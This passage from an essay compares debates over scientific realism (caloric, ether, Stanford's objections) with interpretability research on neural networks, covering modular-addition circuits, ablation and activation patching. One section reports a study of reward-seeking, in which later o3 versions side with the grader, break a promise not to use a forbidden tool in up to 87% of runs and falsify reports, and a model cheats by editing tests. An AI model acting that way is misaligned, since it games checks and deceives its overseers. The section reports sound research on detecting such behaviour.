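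Laplace's own derivation was less straightforward. He needed the ratio of the two heat capacities, but nobody had published a measurement when he first attempted the calculation. In 1816, he used an experiment by François Delaroche and Jacques Bérard, who had found that air at 36% higher pressure gave off 24% more heat per unit of volume. Laplace assumed that the heat given off was proportional to the total caloric in the air, and got a ratio of 0.36/0.24, or 1.5. Finn points out that the 24% should also have been 36%, and that the experiment was irrelevant to the ratio anyway. By 1822, Laplace had a different theory of caloric, which he fitted to the same faulty result. He did not use a direct measurement of the ratio, by Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and Jean-Joseph Welter, until 1823.

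| Year | What Laplace assumed about heat | Ratio used | Calculated speed (m/s) | Measured speed he cited (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816 | The heat that air gives off is proportional to its total caloric | 1.5 | 345.4 | 337.2 |
| 1822 | Pressure is proportional to the square of the free caloric | 1.6 | about 358 | 337.2 |
| 1823 | Nothing about its nature | 1.3748 | 337.7 | 340.9 |

Finn calls Laplace's 1823 calculation of the speed of sound "essentially independent of any theory of heat", so Psillos is right about that one. But Laplace's 1816 calculation, which came within 3% of the measured speed, depended on a false assumption about caloric. A realist can dismiss that success as luck, since one error happened to compensate for another, but people at the time had no way of knowing this.

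In *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, Chang (2003) rejects Psillos's account of caloric. He argues that beliefs about the properties of the material fluid, which later theories rejected, were central to the theory's successes. Laplace did explain the warming of compressed air by the release of latent caloric, and the nineteenth-century historian William Whewell wrote that Laplace's general hypothesis about gases "goes entirely upon the materiality" of heat. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as contributing to a success. Caloric helped Laplace think of and explain his correction to Newton's calculation of the speed of sound, but the correction does not follow from caloric any better than from rival theories. If only the derivation matters, Psillos is right about this case. That would not answer Chang's other argument, that a belief's preservation through changes of theory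 is no reason to think it true.

Sadi Carnot's 1824 work on heat engines is a harder case for Psillos, who says that Carnot found the conditions for getting the most work from heat without assuming that heat is conserved. Norton (2026) disagrees in *Small-r realism*. Carnot pictured an engine as passing heat from a hot body to a cold one because he thought that heat could not be destroyed. Without that assumption, the natural guess is that an engine could turn all its heat into work, far more than Carnot's limit allows. William Thomson later recovered the limit without conserved heat, but only by adding a new assumption, which became the second law of thermodynamics. No such replacement existed in 1824, so the false assumption seems to pass Psillos's test.

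### The charge of hindsight

Philosophers who study a discarded theory already know which parts of it later scientists kept. If they use this knowledge to decide which parts produced the theory's success, they will find that those parts survived. In *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, Stanford (2003) argues that such a match does not support realism. To know what to believe now, we need criteria that people could have applied to past theories at the time and that we can apply to current ones.

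Psillos had anticipated this charge and replied that scientists themselves distinguish the well-supported parts of their theories from the speculative ones, and that the parts they trust tend to survive. On his account, Antoine Lavoisier, Laplace and Carnot were all wary of the claim that heat is a fluid. If so, philosophers don't need hindsight, because they can look at which parts of a theory scientists trusted at the time.

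Stanford answers with examples of experts who were confidently wrong about what their theories required. James Clerk Maxwell, whose equations describe electricity, magnetism and light, concluded that when energy travels from one body to another, "there must be a medium or substance in which the energy exists" on the way. Physicists now think that an electromagnetic field can carry energy through empty space. In 1892, the biologist August Weismann argued that different kinds of cell could not have different properties unless they contained different hereditary material. Biologists now hold that nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes but use different ones. Lavoisier wrote in 1785 that one could hardly think about heat without accepting that a special fluid exists.

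Stanford builds a new pessimistic induction from these cases. Scientists have repeatedly misjudged which parts of their theories were necessary for success, so today's scientists may be misjudging them too. This argument works even if every successful theory contains some true working posits, because a realist who cannot identify them still does not know what to believe.

Laplace's behaviour in 1823 supports Stanford. He had calculated the speed of sound without any theory of heat, and he then used the new ratio to work out what Delaroche and Bérard should have found. He expected the heat to rise by a factor of 1.249, and they had reported 1.24. According to Finn, Laplace took this as good confirmation of his views on caloric, although the 1.24 figure was wrong. In *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, Cañas (2025) argues that ordinary standards of historical accuracy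 can settle what Lavoisier and the chemist Joseph Black thought about heat as matter. That would settle whether Psillos has read them correctly, but Maxwell and Weismann would still be counterexamples to the general rule.

Even with hindsight, realists disagree about which parts of a theory earned its success. Kitcher treats the ether as idle, whereas Psillos accepts that it played a crucial role in nineteenth-century optics and argues that the word "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along. Stanford (2002), in *No Refuge for Realism*, objects that Kitcher's criterion makes every posit idle and that Psillos's own examples refute the criterion Psillos proposes.

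Kitcher admits that we may be wrong about some of our working posits. He compares us to an author who believes each main thesis in her book but says in the preface that there must be a mistake somewhere. The comparison is too generous because, as Stanford points out, physicists now think that believers in the ether or caloric were wrong about their main thesis rather than a minor detail.

### False assumptions that did the work

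Timothy Lyons has collected cases in which scientists derived striking predictions from false assumptions. In 1609, Kepler published a prediction that the Sun rotates. He thought that planets would stop if nothing pushed them, and that a force from the turning Sun swept them around. Within a few years, observers of sunspots found that the Sun does turn, and in the same direction as the planets. Both assumptions were false, since planets need no push to keep moving and the Sun pulls them inwards. A realist can reply that the prediction was so coarse that a guess might have been right. When Kepler was more specific, he suggested that a rotation takes about three days, but it takes about 25.

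Realists cannot dismiss every counterexample by saying that the theory's predictions were coarse. Lyons later drew further counterexamples from the history of celestial mechanics, which includes some of the most precise predictions in science. Tulodziecki (2016) argues in *Against Selective Realism(s)* that even the updated versions of selective realism are defeated by the zymotic theory of disease, a nineteenth-century theory that likened disease to fermentation.

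Lyons also attacks the wording of Psillos's test. He points out, as Badino (2016) recounts in *How To Make Selective Realism More Selective (and More Realist Too)*, that some other hypothesis, however unappealing, will always yield the same prediction, so strictly speaking no hypothesis is essential. Psillos could limit the competition to hypotheses that people have actually thought of, but then whether a posit is essential depends on the date. Maxwell could not conceive of light without a medium, so by this standard the ether was essential in 1873 and became idle later. Lyons concludes that credit should go to everything scientists actually used, including mystical beliefs and mistaken calculations, and his point is that nobody could be a realist about all of that.

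### How little does a derivation need?

Le Verrier's calculation suggests that realists can look for the weakest assumption that would have been enough for a theory's success. His orbit put Neptune about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, whereas the true figure is about 30. Astronomers still found the planet within a degree of the predicted position, because at that time the direction did not depend much on the exact distance. The Titius–Bode law contributed by giving Le Verrier a distance to start from, but it would have been enough to make the much weaker, and true, assumption that the planet lay within a broad range beyond Uranus.

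Vickers (2017) turns this into a general reply in *Understanding the selective realist defence against the PMI* (PMI stands for pessimistic meta-induction, another name for the pessimistic induction). He argues that a proposition can contribute to a derivation without deserving belief. When a false assumption implies a weaker one that would have sufficed, the success supports only the weaker one. He also argues that realists can answer historical counterexamples just by showing that the posits we now reject did not require belief, without listing every working posit.

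This reply makes the realist's task easier, but it needs a limit on how far assumptions can be weakened. For any prediction *P*, the weakest assumption that will complete the derivation is "if *H′* and *A* are true, then *P* is true". This assumption doesn't describe anything that *H* described, so a realist who always settles for the weakest sufficient assumption will believe only the predictions. One way to set a limit is to require a single assumption that supports many different predictions. The claim that compression warms air meets this requirement because it supports predictions about both sound and experiments with gas in closed vessels.

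Juha Saatsi (2005) argues that realists can justify belief in many unobservable things by examining particular inferences in science, rather than by a general appeal to explanation. In his work on Fresnel, he also argues that a theory's success may depend on a property that very different things can share. For example, a mechanical ether and an electromagnetic field can both satisfy the conditions that Fresnel's derivation required at the boundary between two materials. The same idea fits Laplace's correction, which requires air to absorb heat in a certain way when its pressure and volume change. This could be true whether heat is a fluid or a form of energy.

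Saatsi's proposal explains how Fresnel could succeed while being wrong about what light is made of, but it is less helpful for predicting which of our own beliefs will last. Almost any two theories will share some property if we describe it abstractly enough, and without the later theory we may not know how abstract the description should be.

### Varying the unknown detail

In the late 2010s, the philosophers Porter Williams and James Fraser proposed a criterion that can be applied without waiting for the next theory. They took it from particle physics, where physicists expect their current theories to fail at very short distances and treat them as effective theories, which hold only over a limited range of scales. Physicists can represent the unknown short-distance physics by adding terms to their equations and varying the strengths of those terms. Some of the effects only change the values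 of a few quantities, such as masses and charges, which physicists set by measurement anyway. The remaining effects usually shrink rapidly at lower energies. If a term's effect is proportional to (*E*/*Λ*)², where *E* is the energy of the experiment and *Λ* is the energy at which the new physics matters, then at a thousandth of *Λ* the effect is about one part in a million. Williams and Fraser recommend believing the claims that stay the same when these terms are varied.

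Laplace unintentionally ran a small experiment of this kind on his own theory. Between 1803 and 1823 he repeatedly changed his account of how caloric produces pressure, but he kept the claim that compression warms the air and speeds up sound. In 1823, Siméon Denis Poisson also calculated the speed of sound without committing to any theory of heat. A careful reader that year could have concluded that the warming deserved more trust than caloric, decades before physicists gave caloric up.

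The ether shows how the method can fail. Nineteenth-century physicists built many mechanical models of it, including an elastic solid. The details varied a great deal, but every model included a material medium for light, which is the part physicists now reject. Varying the details tests a claim only against the alternatives that someone has included. The philosopher Laura Ruetsche has raised a similar worry about effective theories, because the true short-distance physics may lie outside the range of theories that physicists vary.

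Saatsi objects that this kind of realism commits us to too many things. He was criticizing a version that Matthias Egg developed in 2021, and one of his examples is Newtonian mechanics. Newton's gravitational force gives excellent predictions for slow bodies in weak gravity, and those predictions hold up whatever the finer details of physics are. The force should therefore be real by the effective realist's standard. But there is no such force in general relativity, where falling bodies follow the curvature of spacetime. The stability of Newton's predictions is a good reason to keep using them for satellites and tides, but it does not show that the force exists.

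### Criteria for a theory still in use

Vickers gives the most modest criterion that people can apply in advance. They can remove or weaken an assumption in a current derivation, much as researchers ablate parts of a network, and see whether the prediction still follows. If it does, that success gives no reason to believe the original assumption. In *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, Vickers considers a "recipe" for identifying at least some working and idle posits before a theory is replaced. This is less than realists originally wanted, but Stanford's examples count against it less heavily, because checking whether a calculation uses an assumption is a matter of logic, while Maxwell's mistake was about what could possibly carry energy.

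Two other proposals look beyond single derivations. Peters, in *What Elements of Successful Scientific Theories Are the Correct Targets for "Selective" Scientific Realism?*, agrees that realists must be able to identify a theory's essential parts in advance, and adds that these parts should explain the theory's success as a whole. He proposes to identify them by how they unify that success. Badino asks whether scientists have used a posit repeatedly and with reliable methods. His example is the slow rotation of the Moon's orbit, for which Newton's theory at first gave only half the observed value. Some astronomers suspected a resisting medium in space. In 1749, Alexis Clairaut showed that a more exact calculation from the law of gravitation supplied the missing half. The medium could also account for the motion, but Leonhard Euler had tried to include it in the general equations and found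 them unmanageable. Badino's criterion would also disqualify Laplace's result of 1816, which came from a single faulty experiment. The criterion is less effective against a mistake that an entire field repeats, such as the ether, which physicists used for most of a century.

Egg's earlier paper on Kitcher proposes a causal criterion. Wolfgang Pauli suggested the neutrino in 1930 to account for energy that seemed to disappear in a kind of radioactive decay, and Enrico Fermi then built a successful theory on it. Egg compares the neutrino's status around 1950 to that of the ether in the late nineteenth century, because physicists accepted both mainly as parts of successful theories. By 1956, Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan had detected events that neutrinos caused by striking protons, and had tested other possible causes of the signals. Egg argues that this detection justified belief in neutrinos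 in a way that the success of Fermi's theory had not. Stanford has objected that scientists also gave caloric and phlogiston direct causal roles. Egg replies that few discarded posits have passed the stricter test of bringing about an event that would not otherwise have happened. But he admits that a posit such as the neutrino can pass this test while its nature remains obscure.

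## Does behaviour reveal which mechanism produced it?

We can read Le Verrier's calculation to see what his prediction depended on, but a trained network comes with no such calculation. Anyone who sees only its answers has to infer the mechanism from them. The philosopher Ned Block devised a thought experiment in which this inference fails even though the answers are excellent.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. A huge team of programmers first lists every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are all sensible. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next sentence from it. It responds sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did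 all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Whether or not that is right, looking up a reply and working one out are different mechanisms, and someone who talked to a machine for an hour might not be able to tell which one it used.

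In another of Block's examples, a man called Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once. He copies each one's moves against the other, so he seems to play brilliantly in both games. Anyone who compared the two games would notice that they were identical. Comparing cases can therefore reveal a mechanism that no single case would.

### What memory limits and new cases rule out

An obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible.

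That reply is enough for a claim about the concept of intelligence, but the objection still matters for real networks. A network with a trillion weights could not store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so it must produce at least some of its replies in another way. This does not mean that it reasons, because, as Block points out, a smaller list of conversations could be combined with simple tricks. Joseph Weizenbaum's program, for example, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and asking about them. The argument from size also relies on knowing how large the network is, which behaviour alone would not reveal.

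For small tasks, memory limits rule out few mechanisms. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero at a fixed point called the modulus, much as the hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 when the modulus is 12. With a modulus of 59, there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, and a small network could memorise the answer to each.

New cases are more informative. If researchers train a network on some of the sums and test it on the rest, a network that has only memorised the training answers should get about one new sum in 59 right. But a high score can still mislead. Suppose the training set contains a random 90% of the sums, and the network has memorised them but ignores the order of the two numbers. If 8 + 6 is new, the network will usually have stored the answer to 6 + 8. This shortcut would get about 90% of the new sums right, so a score of 100% would rule it out.

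A network's mechanism can also change before its test scores do. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied networks that learned their training sums early but became accurate on new ones only much later, a delay known as grokking. They divided training into memorisation, the formation of a general circuit and the removal of the memorising parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that the general circuit grew gradually while accuracy on new sums was still low. Two versions of a network from this period could therefore have similar scores even though one contained much more of the general circuit.

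### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that the general circuit turns addition into rotation. The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. If *p* is the modulus and *k* is a whole number that sets the spacing, let *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The number *a* then becomes the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). To add *a* and *b*, the network combines their points using two identities from school trigonometry:

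cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*

The right answer scores 1 and the others score less. A sum that goes past the modulus causes no difficulty, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same point.

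With only one circle, a small error could produce a wrong answer. For a modulus of 59 and *k* = 1, the answers on either side of the right one score 0.994. The networks therefore use several circles with different values of *k* and add up the scores. A wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the clock and described another, the pizza. They trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply information about *a* by information about *b*, as the clock requires. The other had constant attention, which gives both numbers the same fixed weight, so the later layers receive only the sum of the two points.

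The pizza algorithm works with the point halfway between *a* and *b*, which lies inside the circle:

½(cos *wa* + cos *wb*, sin *wa* + sin *wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The part in the last pair of brackets gives a direction, which depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network can read the answer from the line. The midpoint may fall on either side of the centre, so the network uses absolute values, which simple units can compute, to treat both sides alike. It also has to double the angle to get from half the sum to the whole sum. The approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t* does this, and gives each answer *c* a score of roughly

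|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

This is the clock's score multiplied by a number that depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. Four sums whose answer is 2 show the effect on a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1.

| Sum | Clock score for 2 | Clock score for the best wrong answer | Pizza score for 2 | Pizza score for the best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
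| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 11 + 3 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The pizza gives the right answer to the first three sums, but its lead over the best wrong answer shrinks. It fails on 10 + 4 because those numbers are opposite each other on the clock. Their midpoint is the centre, which is also the midpoint of 11 and 5, whose sum is 4. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

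Both of Zhong's networks answered every sum correctly, but the scores they gave to the right answers distinguished their algorithms. Zhong and colleagues measured how much this score varied among pairs of numbers with the same difference, and divided that by how much it varied overall. If the difference between the numbers determines the score, as in the pizza algorithm, this ratio should be close to 0. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

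An experiment on the networks' internals supported the same conclusion. When the researchers left the constant-attention network with only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular differences between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

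Some networks seemed to mix the two algorithms. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained met the researchers' strict standard for arranging numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

### Two algorithms or one?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza have much more in common than Zhong thought. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats them as versions of one abstract algorithm modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

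Because 59 is prime, the problem cannot be divided into smaller ones like this. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with approximate groups. Each neuron in the first layer is active when the answer belongs to a certain group of neighbouring numbers on one of the circles. Each circle groups the numbers differently, so the network can find the answer where the active groups overlap. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a network of connections in the same order but store their lists differently.

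This description is specific enough to test, even though almost any two mechanisms look alike at some level of abstraction, as the ether and the electromagnetic field do. It predicts that the number of circles grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for many moduli and several kinds of network. They also replaced first-layer neurons with simple waves fitted to the neurons' activity, and the networks stayed accurate across many training settings.

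Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the pure clock does not occur in practice. In networks that Zhong had published, they found the pizza's disc of midpoints in the supposed clock as well as in the pizza. In both, the neurons were most active when the two numbers were close together on the circle. They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs, and those with ordinary and constant attention showed almost the same patterns. A design that received the two numbers side by side, rather than added together, kept their positions separate in its first layer.

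The difference in confidence between Zhong's networks is still real, but it may distinguish two variants of one mechanism rather than two unrelated mechanisms. How much behaviour reveals therefore depends on how detailed a description we want. If nearly every network that learns modular addition uses the abstract algorithm, perfect accuracy on new sums is good evidence for it. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) supports that premise by finding similar wave patterns in transformers and in simpler networks with two different activation functions. However, the inference relies on what researchers have learned by examining the internals of other networks, since a complete table of the 3,481 answers would be just as accurate without using any circles.

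### One picture from two very different networks

Zhong's networks gave the same answers but with different confidence. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, 2025) compared networks whose entire output was effectively identical. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so one picture shows the network's behaviour on every input.

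One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from 15 options. Their choices altered the networks that produced the pictures, and one line of breeding led to a symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues then used a standard method to train a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to copy the skull, and the two pictures look the same.

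The researchers could also draw each neuron's activity as a picture. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are a patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output.

They then changed one weight at a time and redrew the skull. In the bred network, changing some weights opened the mouth or made the skull wink, and the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can agree in everything observed and still differ under intervention.

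The contrast between the two networks remained when Kumar and colleagues divided up the activations in other ways and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. These checks address the possible objection that the trained network is well organised along directions that combine many neurons, which looking at single neurons and weights would miss. The researchers chose the examples they display to show both networks at their best, but published the full set.

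The experiment shows that even complete knowledge of a network's behaviour can leave its organisation open. It says less about how common such disorder is, because the networks are tiny and one of them has an unusual history. For language models, Kumar and colleagues offer behavioural hints. The early model GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials out of three, but each time it said that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10 animals. These errors suggest that it did not use one general method of addition. A newer model that passes the test might have such a method, or it might have separate methods that all work. (Researchers have since examined the addition mechanism inside a version of Claude directly.)

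### Serving the grader or the developer

Two mechanisms that behave the same in ordinary conditions can also differ in safety. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model could learn to do what its users and developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

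Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by giving models conflicting beliefs about what the grader and the other parties want, then observing whose wishes the models followed. A belief here is information the model can use in choosing what to do.

Changing only the belief about the grader was not enough. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. Similarly, in an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that a fictional EU law required a particular style. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

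They therefore trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one option and the other party prefers the opposite, while in the other copy's these preferences are reversed. If both copies tend to choose whatever their grader prefers, the model is serving the grader. The researchers used documents rather than instructions in the prompt partly because a model might recognise an instruction as a test.

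To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. With an unfamiliar model, though, nobody would know whether such a result showed the model's actual leaning or an error in the method.

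They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader on questions of coding style. Their responses changed much less in conflicts between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. That makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents, since better absorption should have affected every conflict.

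In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader wants the task completed and the leadership wants honesty | Taught the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that served the leadership would have broken its promise more often in the second condition. The late version broke it far less often, and a second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. Someone who had seen only the 9% figure might have concluded that the late version was more honest than the early one.

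The method also gave sensible results on models that the researchers had not trained themselves. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points for this version and 33 for the original.

The o3 evidence comes from only one training run and mostly from short tasks. The extra training could have changed more than the intended beliefs, and if a model shows no preference for the grader, the documents may have failed to influence it. The method also cannot distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, because both would side with the grader while a grader is present.

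### Which behaviour narrows the candidates?

Like tests of accuracy, behaviour is informative only where the candidate mechanisms make different behaviour likely. Testing Zhong's networks on more sums of the same kind could not distinguish them, and a long record of honest behaviour under an honest grader would not show whom a model serves. Errors, differences in confidence and responses to conflicting aims are more useful.

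Even a well-chosen test case can distinguish only between mechanisms that someone has thought of. Before Zhong's paper, a researcher who knew only about memorisation and the clock could have tested a constant-attention network on new sums, ruled out memorisation and wrongly concluded that the network was using the clock. Maxwell made the same kind of mistake about the ether.

No choice of pixels could have distinguished the two skull networks, because their outputs matched at every pixel. Kumar and colleagues found the difference by looking inside the networks and changing weights. Højmark and colleagues also changed weights, through further training, but they observed only the models' resulting behaviour. Their experiment is strong evidence that the late version of o3 bases its choices on information about the grader. It does not identify the activations that carry this information or the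 parts of the network that use it.

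## What do interventions show about which features a network relies on?

Researchers can change individual activations while a network is running and observe the effect on its output. They can then restore the original activations and try a different change on the same input. Such experiments test which activations carry a piece of information and which parts of the network use it, questions that the behavioural tests on o3 left open.

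### Removing, replacing and adding

Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and a researcher suspects that one component supplies the location. She can test this by ablating the component, which means overwriting its activation with a neutral value as the model processes the sentence. The later layers then run as usual, and she measures how much less probable "Paris" has become. The neutral value can be zero (zero ablation), the component's average activation over many inputs (mean ablation) or its activation on some other input (resample ablation).

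Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one sentence with its activation on another sentence that has a different answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of storing a component's activation on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, then substituting it when the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

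In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, as researchers did with the "green" feature while Claude wrote its couplet. In another example, from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers activated features for knowing the answer to a question, and Claude's answer was that Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays chess.

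*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats ablation as a test of whether a part is necessary for a behaviour, and patching as a test of whether it is sufficient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is more cautious, holding that ablation suggests necessity only over the inputs tested and that steering suggests sufficiency only in a particular context.

### Scoring a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". They proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this information to a group called name movers, which then copy "Mary" rather than "John" to the output.

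To score the circuit, they used the model's logits, the numbers it gives to all possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. The gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" measures how strongly the model prefers the right name. If *M* is the full model and *F* is the model with the heads outside the circuit ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is:

faithfulness = (*F*(right) − *F*(wrong)) / (*M*(right) − *M*(wrong)) × 100%

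The full model's average gap was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The circuit's gap was 3.10, so its faithfulness was 87%. A score below zero would mean that the circuit's average gap favoured the wrong name, and a score above 100% would mean that its gap in favour of the right name was larger than the full model's.

### Hacking's entity realism

Researchers can remove part of a network, run the same sentence again and see what changes, so they don't have to wait for a better theory to find out which parts were idle. Physicists and philosophers couldn't remove the ether to see whether light still travelled. They could only drop it from a derivation and argue about whether the remaining assumptions were enough to reach the same result.

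In 1983, the philosopher Ian Hacking made this kind of manipulation a criterion of reality. According to his entity realism, we should believe in an unobservable thing if we can routinely use it to produce effects in something else, even if we doubt the theories about it. After hearing how physicists changed the charge on a small metal ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons, he concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". The California features are a good candidate by this standard, because Lindsey and colleagues found them with a sentence about Oakland and then used them to change Claude's answer to a sentence about Dallas.

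Critics object that people can manipulate something successfully while describing it falsely. In 1774, Joseph Priestley produced a gas in which candles burned unusually brightly, and he could make it at will. The gas was oxygen, but he called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston, a substance that does not exist.

Hacking could reply that the gas was real whatever Priestley called it. This reply is less helpful for networks, because nobody doubts that a direction in a network's activations exists, since any list of numbers of the right length defines one. The dispute is about whether the network normally uses the direction and whether its label is right. Successful steering shows that a direction can affect the output, but the network might never use it when no one intervenes.

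### When either of two parts is enough

Ablation can also miss parts that a network does use. Suppose two parts can each produce the right answer alone. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other is enough. Someone who tests the parts one at a time for necessity will conclude that both are idle, even though the network fails when both are removed. Psillos's test of whether a hypothesis is essential has a similar weakness, since a hypothesis fails it if a replacement is available.

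Wang and colleagues designed two tests for this problem. To test completeness, they remove the same parts from the circuit and the full model, and check that the two still perform similarly. If a proposed circuit contains A but not B, removing A makes the circuit fail while the full model still works, which shows that the circuit is missing something. To test minimality, they check that each part of the circuit affects performance once some set of other parts is removed. A passes this test because removing it affects performance when B is absent.

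Removing sets of parts still doesn't distinguish two parts that are always active from one part with a backup:

| Intervention | Answer if A and B are always active | Answer if B becomes active only when A fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | Right | Right |
| Remove A | Right | Right |
| Remove B | Right | Right |
| Remove both | Wrong | Wrong |
| Remove A but hold B at its usual activity | Right | Wrong |

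Only the last test tells the two networks apart. It shows that the network with a backup uses A, not the backup, on ordinary inputs.

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers in GPT-2 small at once, the gap between the two names shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over. The team called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers" and added them to the circuit. The distinction between main heads and backups was not sharp, since four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers before the removal.

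The name movers were originally found through path patching, which changes what a head sends directly to the output while leaving the other heads unchanged. This resembles the last test in the table. A researcher who only removed the name movers as a group and looked at the output would have judged them almost irrelevant.

Even with the backups, the circuit was incomplete. It passed the completeness test when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups such as the name movers. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the circuit and the full model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. A simpler circuit without the backups was about as faithful as the full one, so the researchers could not have found what it lacked from the faithfulness score alone.

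*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation when models recalled facts, and warns that ranking parts by the total effect of removing them can misrepresent the intact network. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how common the compensation is by comparing a head's direct contribution with how much the output changes when the head is removed. If a head contributes 1.0 to the logit gap but the gap falls by only 0.3 without it, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.7. Across models of several sizes and families, many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete.

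It is unclear why networks compensate for missing attention heads, because nobody removes heads in normal use. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, had made GPT-2 robust to losing them.

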